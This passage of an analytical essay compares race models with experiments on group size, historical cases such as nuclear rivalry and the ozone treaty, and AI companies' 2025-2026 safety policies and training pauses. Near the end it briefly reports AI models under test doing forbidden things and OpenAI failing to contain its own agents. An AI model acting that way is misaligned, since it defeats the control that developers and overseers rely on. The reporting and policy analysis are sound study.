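Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe more often at 10%, but the researchers added that version after seeing the first results and used different participants, about 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was not statistically significant.

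The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

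The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe and the player had chosen Safe, which is when a player loses ground, the estimated effect was close to zero. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these later analyses were exploratory and do not establish causation.

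Copying can also spread caution. The researchers built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. When the maximum risk is 90%, the only equilibrium among these strategies is for both players to start Safe and then copy, so neither ever races. This is a simple form of the conditional restraint that lets watchful firms stop in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

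Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether adding more players would have made people more reckless, or how having one rival compares with having none. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in most race models hurts everyone. If a setback had hurt both players, they might have been more willing to hold back together, or each might have ignored the danger to the other.

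Earlier contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review provide some indirect evidence about larger numbers of competitors. People often took more risk when they were unlikely to win and when the winner took more of the prize. Extra competitors make each player less likely to win, so this fits the models in which a race with more competitors is more dangerous.

### Sellers who undercut each other

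Economists have used experimental markets to study the effect of the number of competitors. Sellers do best as a group if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. High prices hurt customers, but the sellers face the same problem as powers that would all benefit from restraint.

In *Price competition and market concentration*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) had students compete in groups of two, three or four. Each student bid a whole number from 2 to 100. The lowest bidder earned their bid in points, tied lowest bidders split the points, and everyone else earned nothing. With any group size, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to bid 2, because someone can gain by undercutting any higher bid. The students played ten rounds, usually against different rivals, so they had little chance to build trust.

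| Competitors | Average winning bid in round 1 | Average winning bid in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 37 |
| 3 | 19 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 |

In the first round, students bid about the same in groups of two, three and four, and the winning bids differed mainly because the lowest of four bids is usually lower than the lowest of two. By the tenth round, groups of three and four had nearly reached the equilibrium, while pairs were still far above it. In further sessions that drew pairs from 24 students instead of 12, the final winning bid was lower, about 22, but still far from 2.

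A seller with no rivals would charge 100. The winning price falls to 37 with one rival, 4 with two and 2 with three. As in many of the race models, the first rival makes the largest difference. In theory, the first rival should have caused the whole drop, but pairs of sellers showed considerable restraint, which disappeared when a third seller joined.

Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that occasional high bids might explain this. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of bidding 100 and otherwise bids 2. Against one rival, a bid of 99 earns about 5 points on average and a bid of 2 earns about 1. Against two rivals, a bid of 99 wins only if both rivals bid 100, so it earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.7 for a bid of 2. A seller who bids high needs every rival to bid high too, and this quickly becomes unlikely as the number of rivals grows.

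In other market experiments, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production is free. One firm can earn 2,500. In equilibrium, two firms together earn 89% of that and four together earn 64%, so theory already predicts fiercer competition with more firms. The experiments test whether people produce less than the theory predicts.

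Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, found more such restraint with two firms than with four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later supporting results. Roux and Thöni replicated the finding in 2015, and Fonseca and colleagues found in 2018 that restraint increased when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more restraint with two firms than with three, but the difference wasn't significant when the players were managers.

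These later results come from versions of the games in which players could not talk to each other or, in Roux and Thöni's case, punish each other. States can do both, and the effect of numbers could be quite different when they do. More time seems to help pairs more than larger groups. When experimenters extended play to 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly learned to hold back, but no group of four did so permanently.

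### Groups that pay for a shared benefit

Experiments on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed, often find that larger groups cooperate at least as well as small ones. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, gave each player 50 tokens a round. A player earned one cent for each token kept. If the player gave a token to the group, every member received a fixed return, such as 0.3 cents. The giver lost 0.7 cents whatever the others did, but the group as a whole received 1.2 cents if it had four members and 30 cents if it had 100.

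The experiments involved 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. With a return of 0.3 cents, the groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75 cents, group size made no clear difference. When groups of 40 played with a return of only 0.03 cents, giving fell steeply over the ten rounds.

Most of these students played over several days for course credit, and the computer recorded a gift of zero for anyone who missed a round. In the later rounds, 35% to 45% of the members of the groups of 100 did not take part, so those who did gave more than the averages suggest. In a few groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session, people gave more than those playing for credit.

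The result also holds outside universities. For *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* (2016), Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman recruited 1,110 members of the general population and found that a tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10%. That is a small effect for such a large change, but it is in the opposite direction to the effect found in markets.

In *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested a harder case, in which each person's gift made almost no difference to anybody. They connected four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. The table shows the results of their first series. A gift of one euro benefits the group as a whole only if each member gets back more than one euro divided by the number of members. The third column shows how far the return exceeds that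 minimum.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro given | Excess over the minimum | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | €0.02 | €0.003 | 11.1% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €0.010 | 13.4% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €0.023 | 20.2% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €0.030 | 22.8% |
| 8 | €0.25 | €0.125 | 26.9% |

Raising the group size from 60 to 100 increased giving by two or three percentage points, while doubling the return increased it by about nine. Weimann and colleagues think people give more when the benefit of cooperating is easier to see, and they use the excess in the third column to measure how easy it is to see. They proposed this after seeing these results, then tested eight more combinations of group size and return, which they say supported the idea.

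None of these groups cooperated well for long. By the tenth round, the groups of eight gave 13% of their money and the larger groups gave between 3% and 8%. Cooperation in large groups doesn't necessarily collapse at once, contrary to what some theorists had expected, but people in groups of every size learned to give less.

### Why markets and public goods give different results

In the price game, the lowest bidder takes everything, so one player who bids low can ruin restraint for the rest, whereas a player who gives nothing in a public-goods game leaves the others' contributions intact. An extra seller also has to share the same customers, while an extra group member raises the total value of each contribution. If each cent contributed returns 0.3 cents to every member, full cooperation would earn each player an extra 10 cents a round in a group of four and $14.50 in a group of 100.

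A race for a single prize therefore looks more like the price game, and joint efforts to reduce a shared danger look more like a public good. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) find that even in a public-goods game, a larger group can both tempt more people to rely on others and raise the gain from cooperating. In their model, the temptation outweighs the gain in relatively large groups, and the reverse holds in relatively small ones.

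In the experiments where larger groups did well, each member's return on contributing stayed the same as the group grew. Powers' returns would fall as their number grew, because dividing the same world among more powers gives each a smaller share of any benefit. This difference matters a great deal. Suppose holding back from a dangerous technology means giving up 100 units of benefit worldwide and prevents losses of 300. If there are n equal powers, each gives up 100/n by holding back, which saves the world 300/n, and its own share of that saving is 300/n². Its return per unit given up is therefore 3/n, which is 3 for one power, 1.5 for two, 0.75 for four and 0.3 for ten. One or two powers would hold back without any agreement, because the return is above 1, while four or ten would face a coordination problem.

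Isaac and colleagues tested groups of four with a return of 0.75 and groups of ten with a return of 0.3, and the groups of four consistently gave more. In the experiment in the German laboratories, each euro contributed was worth two euros in total both to a group of eight with a return of €0.25 and to a group of 100 with a return of €0.02, but the group of eight gave twice as large a share. Isaac and Walker (1988) had earlier found, in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, that larger groups do worse when the return falls as the group grows. So if more powers means smaller powers, the evidence from public goods agrees with the evidence from markets after all.

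But in this example the powers' size matters as well as their number. A power with half the world's resources would have a return of 1.5 and hold back by itself, even if 50 small powers shared the other half. A world of 51 powers could then be safer than a world of four equal ones, provided that the small powers could not cause the disaster alone or overtake the large one while it held back.

### From players to powers

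These games show that a small change in the number of players can alter behavior even when theory predicts no change, and that the direction of the effect depends on the payoffs. They are much weaker evidence about the choice between one power and several. A lone player has nobody to undercut and no group to contribute to, so the experiments don't test whether a single decision-maker would be careful or wise.

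The players are also subject to a higher authority, the experimenter, who enforces the rules, pays the winnings and prevents anyone from seizing what another has earned. A player who trusts the wrong person loses a few pounds, while a power that makes the same mistake could be conquered. These higher stakes could make real powers more cautious about an accident that would destroy them, but also less willing to give up a lead.

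Superhuman AI systems might not share the human habits behind these results. If pairs of sellers keep prices high because people occasionally bid too much, agents that never made such mistakes might immediately charge the lowest price. A single rival would then be enough to bring prices all the way down, as the theory predicts. But such agents might also be better than people at recognizing and protecting a long relationship, which could keep prices high. Experiments with students cannot show which is more likely.

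Even 1,200 rounds would not reproduce competition over centuries. The long-run arguments depend on early success making later success easier, and the games described here leave this out. In the market and public-goods games, players start each round on an equal footing, and a seller who wins ten rounds can't replace the other sellers with copies of itself. In the AI race, a lead carries over to later rounds but doesn't help a company advance faster. An experiment could include this effect by letting the winners of each round control more of the next one.

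## Historical evidence on competition and unity

In history, unlike in the experiments, a society that wins land or people from its neighbors starts the next contest larger. The drawback of historical evidence is that several explanations usually fit the same events.

### How farming spread

People began farming in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago, and later began independently in China, New Guinea and the Americas. In Europe, the frontier between farmers and hunter-gatherers moved about a kilometer a year on average, or about 50 kilometers in a 50-year life, so nobody could have watched farming take over the continent, let alone organized resistance to it. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity as a whole and Stone Age people had no way to make such a choice together.

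Ancient DNA suggests that the first farmers in most of Europe descended mainly from people in what is now Turkey. Farmers therefore largely replaced the local hunter-gatherers instead of converting them to farming. This fits Assadi's account, whether the farmers won fights over land or had more children.

How people first became dependent on farming is a separate question, and one possible explanation doesn't involve rivals. Suppose a band finds that planting grain gets it through a hard winter. Families settle and have more children, and after some generations there are too many people to live by hunting. Each step makes sense to those who take it, and a band alone in its valley could become as dependent on farming as one with hostile neighbors. If farming took hold this way, population growth caused much of the harm, and a single power that failed to foresee the result could have made the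 same choices.

The evidence that early farmers were worse off comes mainly from skeletons. Farmers' skeletons tend to be shorter than those of earlier hunter-gatherers and show more signs of poor diet and disease. But an illness takes time to mark bone, so a marked skeleton may belong to someone who survived a disease that killed others quickly. Early farmers were probably less healthy, though it is hard to tell by how much.

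The spread of farming is good evidence that competition can change how almost everyone lives without anyone deciding that it should. It is much weaker evidence about whether the number of powers matters, because there were thousands of independent groups throughout.

### Competition at different scales

In 2015, Allan Dafoe proposed a more general theory, in which military and economic competition forces societies along much the same technological path, whatever their members would prefer. Historians who study a particular invention often find local arguments and choices that could have gone another way. Dafoe thinks both views can be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of the analysis.

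From the 1630s, Japan's rulers restricted contact with foreigners and kept tight control of guns, and the country had more than two centuries of near-total peace. In 1853, Americans arrived in warships and demanded access to Japanese ports. Within a few decades, Japan had railroads, a conscript army and a modern navy. A historian who studied only the 1750s would see a society choosing its own technology, but over the whole period from 1600 to 1900, competition overrode that choice. The number of powers had not changed much, but steamships had made the ocean a weaker defense, just as better ships did for the Andaman Islanders.

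The theory is hard to test with examples like this one, because if every practice that survives counts as competitive, no evidence could contradict it. A fair test needs a measure of competitive pressure, such as whether a region was united or divided, that doesn't depend on which practices survived.

### Unified China and divided Europe

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe grew rich because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. After Rome fell in the west, kings, nobles, towns and the Church competed for power, and no state ever again ruled most of the continent's people. In China, one dynasty after another reunited the country. Scheidel attributes this difference partly to horsemen from the northern steppe. Their raids encouraged large states to form in China, but most of western Europe was out of their reach.

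In a divided region, no ruler can stop an idea or project everywhere. The king of Portugal turned Columbus down, so Columbus took his plan to Spain. Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven large fleets into the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. The court then ended the voyages, and China had no other ruler to continue them.

There were sensible reasons for both refusals. The Chinese fleets were expensive, and Portugal's experts were right that Columbus had badly underestimated the size of the Earth. Division helped because a project needed only one ruler's support. If each ruler has an independent 10% chance of backing a project, it goes ahead 10% of the time with one ruler, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Having more rulers is an advantage when most are too cautious, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will build a weapon that nearly all have good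 reason to reject.

Kenneth Pomeranz gives a rival explanation in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until well into the eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead because of its accessible coal and the land and resources of the Americas. Political division matters less in this account, although rivalry among European states was one reason they seized colonies.

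Division also can't have been enough by itself. India was divided for much of its history, and Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before the industrial revolution. China produced paper, printing, gunpowder and the compass. One of its most inventive periods was under the Song dynasty (960–1279), which ruled most Chinese people but faced strong rival states to the north, so both sides of the debate can cite that period as evidence.

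Rivalry also did terrible harm. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed several million people in central Europe. But unity did not guarantee peace either. The Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864) killed perhaps 20 million people or more inside the Chinese empire.

### Rivalry and technology since 1820

Comparing two regions leaves too many possible explanations for their differences. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad look for the effect of rivalry in data from 1820 to 2008 on nearly 160 countries and 20 technologies, including railroads and telephones.

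Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and businesses lobby their governments to keep out new technologies that would hurt them. A government that fears other states has more reason to overrule the lobbyists. Stalin expressed this fear in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed.

Milner and Solstad measure how concentrated power is with an index that combines each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. The index would be 1 if one state had everything. When it is 0.28, use of a new technology per person grows by an average of 4.26% a year. When it is 0.24, a typical-sized change, growth is 5.6%. Over 20 years, the faster rate would multiply use per person by about three, and the slower rate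 by 2.3. Less concentrated power also goes with more wars and more military spending.

The study has more than 80,000 observations, but every country faces the same concentration of power in a given year, so there are fewer than 200 separate values of the concentration index. Its largest jumps follow major wars, which affect technology in many other ways. Changes in concentration tend to come before changes in the spread of technology. This is some evidence that concentration affects the spread of technology rather than the reverse, but a third factor could still cause both.

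If the effect is real, whether it is good for people depends on the technology. They are probably better off if railroads spread a third faster, and worse off if dangerous weapons do. Milner and Solstad also suggest that states can withhold technology more easily when a few of them hold most of the power. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

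### One, two and nine nuclear powers

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used one in war since. The United States did not use them against the Soviet Union, even when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

In a 1947 essay for the series *The Future of Socialism*, George Orwell wrote that civilization would probably not last more than a few hundred years. The first possibility he listed was that the United States would use the atomic bomb while the Soviet Union had none, which he thought would solve nothing. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, by contrast, wanted the West in the late 1940s to tell the Soviet Union to join a world government or face war. He expected it to give in. If it refused, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge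 with a single government, provided the war came soon.

In 1946 the American government proposed a peaceful route to a single authority over nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. A United Nations commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

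This looks like a commitment problem, because whichever side gave up its position first would have had to trust the other to follow. If so, a better sequence of steps might have saved the plan. But Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. Some historians also suspect that American officials insisted on the veto clause because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

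The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not make it a singleton. It had only 13 bombs in 1947, while the Soviet army occupied much of eastern Europe. These four years are therefore poor evidence of how a singleton would behave.

The table gives rounded numbers of warheads in military stockpiles. The American figures up to 1986 are official, and the others are estimates by the Federation of American Scientists.

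| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,400 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 |

In the 11 years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the American stockpile grew more than a hundredfold. This fits the models in which the first rival makes the largest difference. But the stockpile had already grown thirteenfold in the two years before 1949, and the Korean War gave the United States another reason to arm from 1950. The Soviet stockpile also kept growing for almost 20 years after the American one began to shrink, so neither side was simply copying the other.

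Seven more countries have since built and kept nuclear weapons, but together they have only about 1,600 warheads. Britain and France settled for a few hundred each, and so did China until its recent expansion. These seven countries therefore added few weapons compared with the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, though they increased the number of governments that could start a nuclear war.

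The two largest powers also learned to cooperate. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to war, they set up a direct line between their capitals and banned most nuclear tests. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defenses, and under a 1987 treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side watched. Their combined nuclear stockpile has fallen by almost 90% since 1986. Most of this reduction came during or after the end of the Cold War, so reduced hostility may explain it as much as inspections do.

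Arms control has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. American officials wanted China to join any successor, but China refused because its arsenal was much smaller, and it is hard to extend an agreement designed for two equals to a third power that is growing.

Three powers are not necessarily more dangerous than two. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) finds little evidence that the uneven multipolar world now emerging is worse for American interests than the alternatives. This finding is limited to American interests, so it doesn't show whether that world is worse for everyone.

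Luck may also account for part of the record. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Two powers avoided nuclear war for 40 years, but nobody knows how likely that outcome was.

### A hundred fishers and nearly 200 states

Larger groups have sometimes cooperated where two superpowers could not. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes a small case. By the early 1970s, the 100 or so fishers who worked the waters off Alanya, Turkey, were fighting over the best places to put their nets. Members of the local fishing cooperative spent more than a decade working out a solution.

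Each September they listed everyone entitled to fish and a set of named sites, spaced far enough apart that one net would not block another. They drew lots for starting positions. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from January to May, so that everyone had a turn at the good sites.

The fishers did not need inspectors, because the crew harmed by a cheater was also the one best placed to catch the cheater. When a crew's turn came at a good site, they had every reason to be there that morning and would immediately notice an intruder. This is the fast, reliable monitoring that the race models require, and it worked among far more than two rivals.

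But the fishers differed from powers in two ways. Turkish law recognized the cooperative's authority, and the fishers left a copy of their list with the mayor and the police. No fisher could use the gains from a few good catches to conquer the others, either. Ostrom also studied Turkish fisheries that had not solved the problem, including those of Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, where the fishers were more numerous or more divided. Alanya shows that 100 rivals can cooperate, but the number of rivals may still matter.

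The agreement to protect the ozone layer is closer to the case of powers, because no government stood above its members. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which at first required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later revisions required them to stop almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated about 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals they used in 1990. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

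The incentives were unusually favorable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to the country, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would be about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries took part. The United States, as the largest user, therefore had good reason to make the cuts whatever the others did, like the large power in the earlier example that keeps half the benefit of its own restraint.

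The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by banning trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Researchers could also detect cheating from a distance. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose after 2012, and researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after researchers reported the rise in 2018.

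Nearly 200 states gave up CFCs, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to give up atomic weapons in 1946. CFCs had substitutes and gave no country a military advantage, so a country that stopped using them early did not risk losing a war because of it. In this comparison, what states stood to gain or lose mattered far more than how many states there were. The ozone agreement is therefore encouraging about states' ability to cooperate against shared dangers in general, but less so about their ability to give up technologies that would help one power dominate another.

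### Whether history tends toward one power

Failures like that of the Baruch Plan convinced some people that the world could not stay divided for long. According to UnHerd, a British opinion website, Russell opened a 1950 essay, *The Future of Mankind*, by predicting that one of three things would happen before the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable occurred. Human life would end, civilization would collapse after an enormous loss of population, or a single government would control all the major weapons of war.

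None of the outcomes Russell predicted happened. UnHerd's suggested reasons include divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism. A more testable explanation is that each side kept enough weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked, and neither could reliably stop incoming missiles. Leaders gradually accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war. Several powers can evidently coexist with nuclear weapons for at least half a century, which Russell thought very unlikely.

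Russell's failed prediction is still only one observation. Suppose someone in 1950 thought two estimates of the chance that one of his outcomes would occur by 2000 were equally likely to be right: 90%, which was Russell's view, and 30%. Since none had occurred by 2000, this person should then have favored the 30% estimate by seven to one. That is a large change, but it leaves a one-in-eight chance that the 90% estimate was right in 1950.

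Writers on the future of AI have recently revived the argument. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests that a single power may seem like the natural end of history partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. His critics answer with examples of consolidation. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Today about seven states cover the same land, and nearly all belong to both the European Union and NATO.

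This change was striking but not steady. Much of it happened within a few years of Napoleon's conquests, and the German Confederation of 1815 had only 39 members. The worldwide number of states has since risen, mainly because empires broke up. United Nations membership grew from 51 states in 1945 to 193 today. Neither figure is a count of powers, since many of these states could not have resisted a strong neighbor. Among the great powers, Milner and Solstad find little variation in polarity over two centuries. Even in 2000, when the United States had no equal, it could not have compelled Russia or China to disarm.

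Those who expect a single power have a better argument than the trend: they think hostile powers are unlikely to go through one technological upheaval after another without one of them gaining a decisive lead. If the chance of one gaining such a lead were 1% a year, the chance of it happening within a century would be 63%. But a single power would also have some chance of breaking up each year. If a breakup were a tenth as likely each year as unification, the world would have one power about 91% of the time in the long run, and if it were ten times as likely, about 9%. Every large empire so far has eventually broken up or lost much of its territory, but this is only a rough guide, because a single world power would have no outside enemies and might have much better surveillance.

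The past two centuries were far from a test of one world power. Milner and Solstad's index of the concentration of power never rises above 0.42 in the years they cover. In a world of 100 states, it would be about 0.49 if four equal powers held all the power and 0.70 if two did. The 200 years of data on many countries may also contain only a handful of independent tests, because the industrial revolution began only once and all the nuclear powers have lived through the same nuclear age.

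The historical evidence is also limited for both sides because the future may differ from the past. Assadi points out that the technology for a world government did not exist for most of history, so humanity's past failure to choose its course is limited evidence that it will keep failing. The apparent freedom of recent centuries may not last either, if the abundance behind it is temporary.

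## What AI companies and governments did under competition in 2025 and 2026

In the race models, companies would all be safer if they slowed down together, and the leading AI companies now describe themselves in much the same way. Their actions are harder to establish, because much of the record comes from their own announcements.

### A promise to pause that came to depend on rivals

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. The original policy matched each level of AI capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic committed to pausing "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

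That pledge applied regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The table gives those commitments as they stand in July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
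| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out, and it describes the situation in most of the race models. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but a rival can't rely on that.

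These commitments also start late. A model counts as highly capable, roughly, once it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or once automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the pace itself has to rise, and that progress much faster than it would have been without AI is not enough. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even a full doubling by that measure would not trigger the commitments.

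Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet. For example, RAND, a research organization, considers its own highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

Poor tests and impossible standards would also trouble a developer with no rivals, but that developer could wait until they improved. Anthropic feared that if it waited while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up its pledge because of competitive pressure it expected, before any rival had forced it to.

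The Wall Street Journal attributed the change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to competition. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this explanation is oversimplified but doesn't seem wrong, and adds that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment. The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise, but weaker evidence that Anthropic became less careful in practice, because the company rewrote the rules before reaching the levels at which it expected them to become unworkable.

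OpenAI had already given itself some similar flexibility. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its safety rules, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and must publicly announce the adjustment.

Other changes are harder to attribute to competition. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards for the first time and, the same month, narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that such thefts hardly affected the dangers in question. That may be right, but a company under pressure to release a model would have had reason to make the same argument.

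### What two chief executives said they would prefer

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that he would prefer a pause, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh use the exchange with Hassabis to introduce their model.

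These are the preferences of players in an assurance game. The answers cost nothing, though, since nobody was offering either man such a pause.

By November, Amodei sounded less willing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. A pause that included every competitor would address only the first of these reasons. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause that everybody joined.

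Amodei does want a slower pace. That preference is hard to represent in a payoff table whose only moves are racing and stopping, and the models in which firms choose their speed capture it better.

### Rivals that held back

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back planned work. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all disclosed cases in which AI models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden.

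| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

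Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restraint led to significant costs and delays to research in August, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says the company's September pause came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI had to decide on the pause without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards.

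OpenAI paused alone, which no player in a prisoner's dilemma would do, so continuing to race must have been worth less to it at the time than that game assumes. But it may have paused for reasons specific to its own business. Both pauses followed failures to contain its own AI agents, and more failures could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits whatever its rivals were doing. A company that stops work to repair its own systems might not stop because of a danger it shares with everyone else. OpenAI also restarted quickly, on October 1 according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

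Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a repair, because Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the lost time.

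The 14-day waiting period may be the most informative of these measures, because Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic accepted on its own about a sixth to a quarter of the delay that its chief executive thinks right. A company would act roughly this way if it were willing to wait a long time only when everyone had to. The gap might also reflect ordinary caution about an untried rule, since Anthropic says it may lengthen the period later.

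### Calls for a slower pace

Employees had asked for something similar before the companies did. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, had 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. It describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down, so the statement is better evidence of fear within the industry than of restraint.

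Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that the four biggest labs, which seldom agree on anything, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their leaders were evidently ready to do so once a rival had spoken first. This would fit a shared wish to slow down, but it would also fit a wish to avoid looking reckless compared with a competitor.

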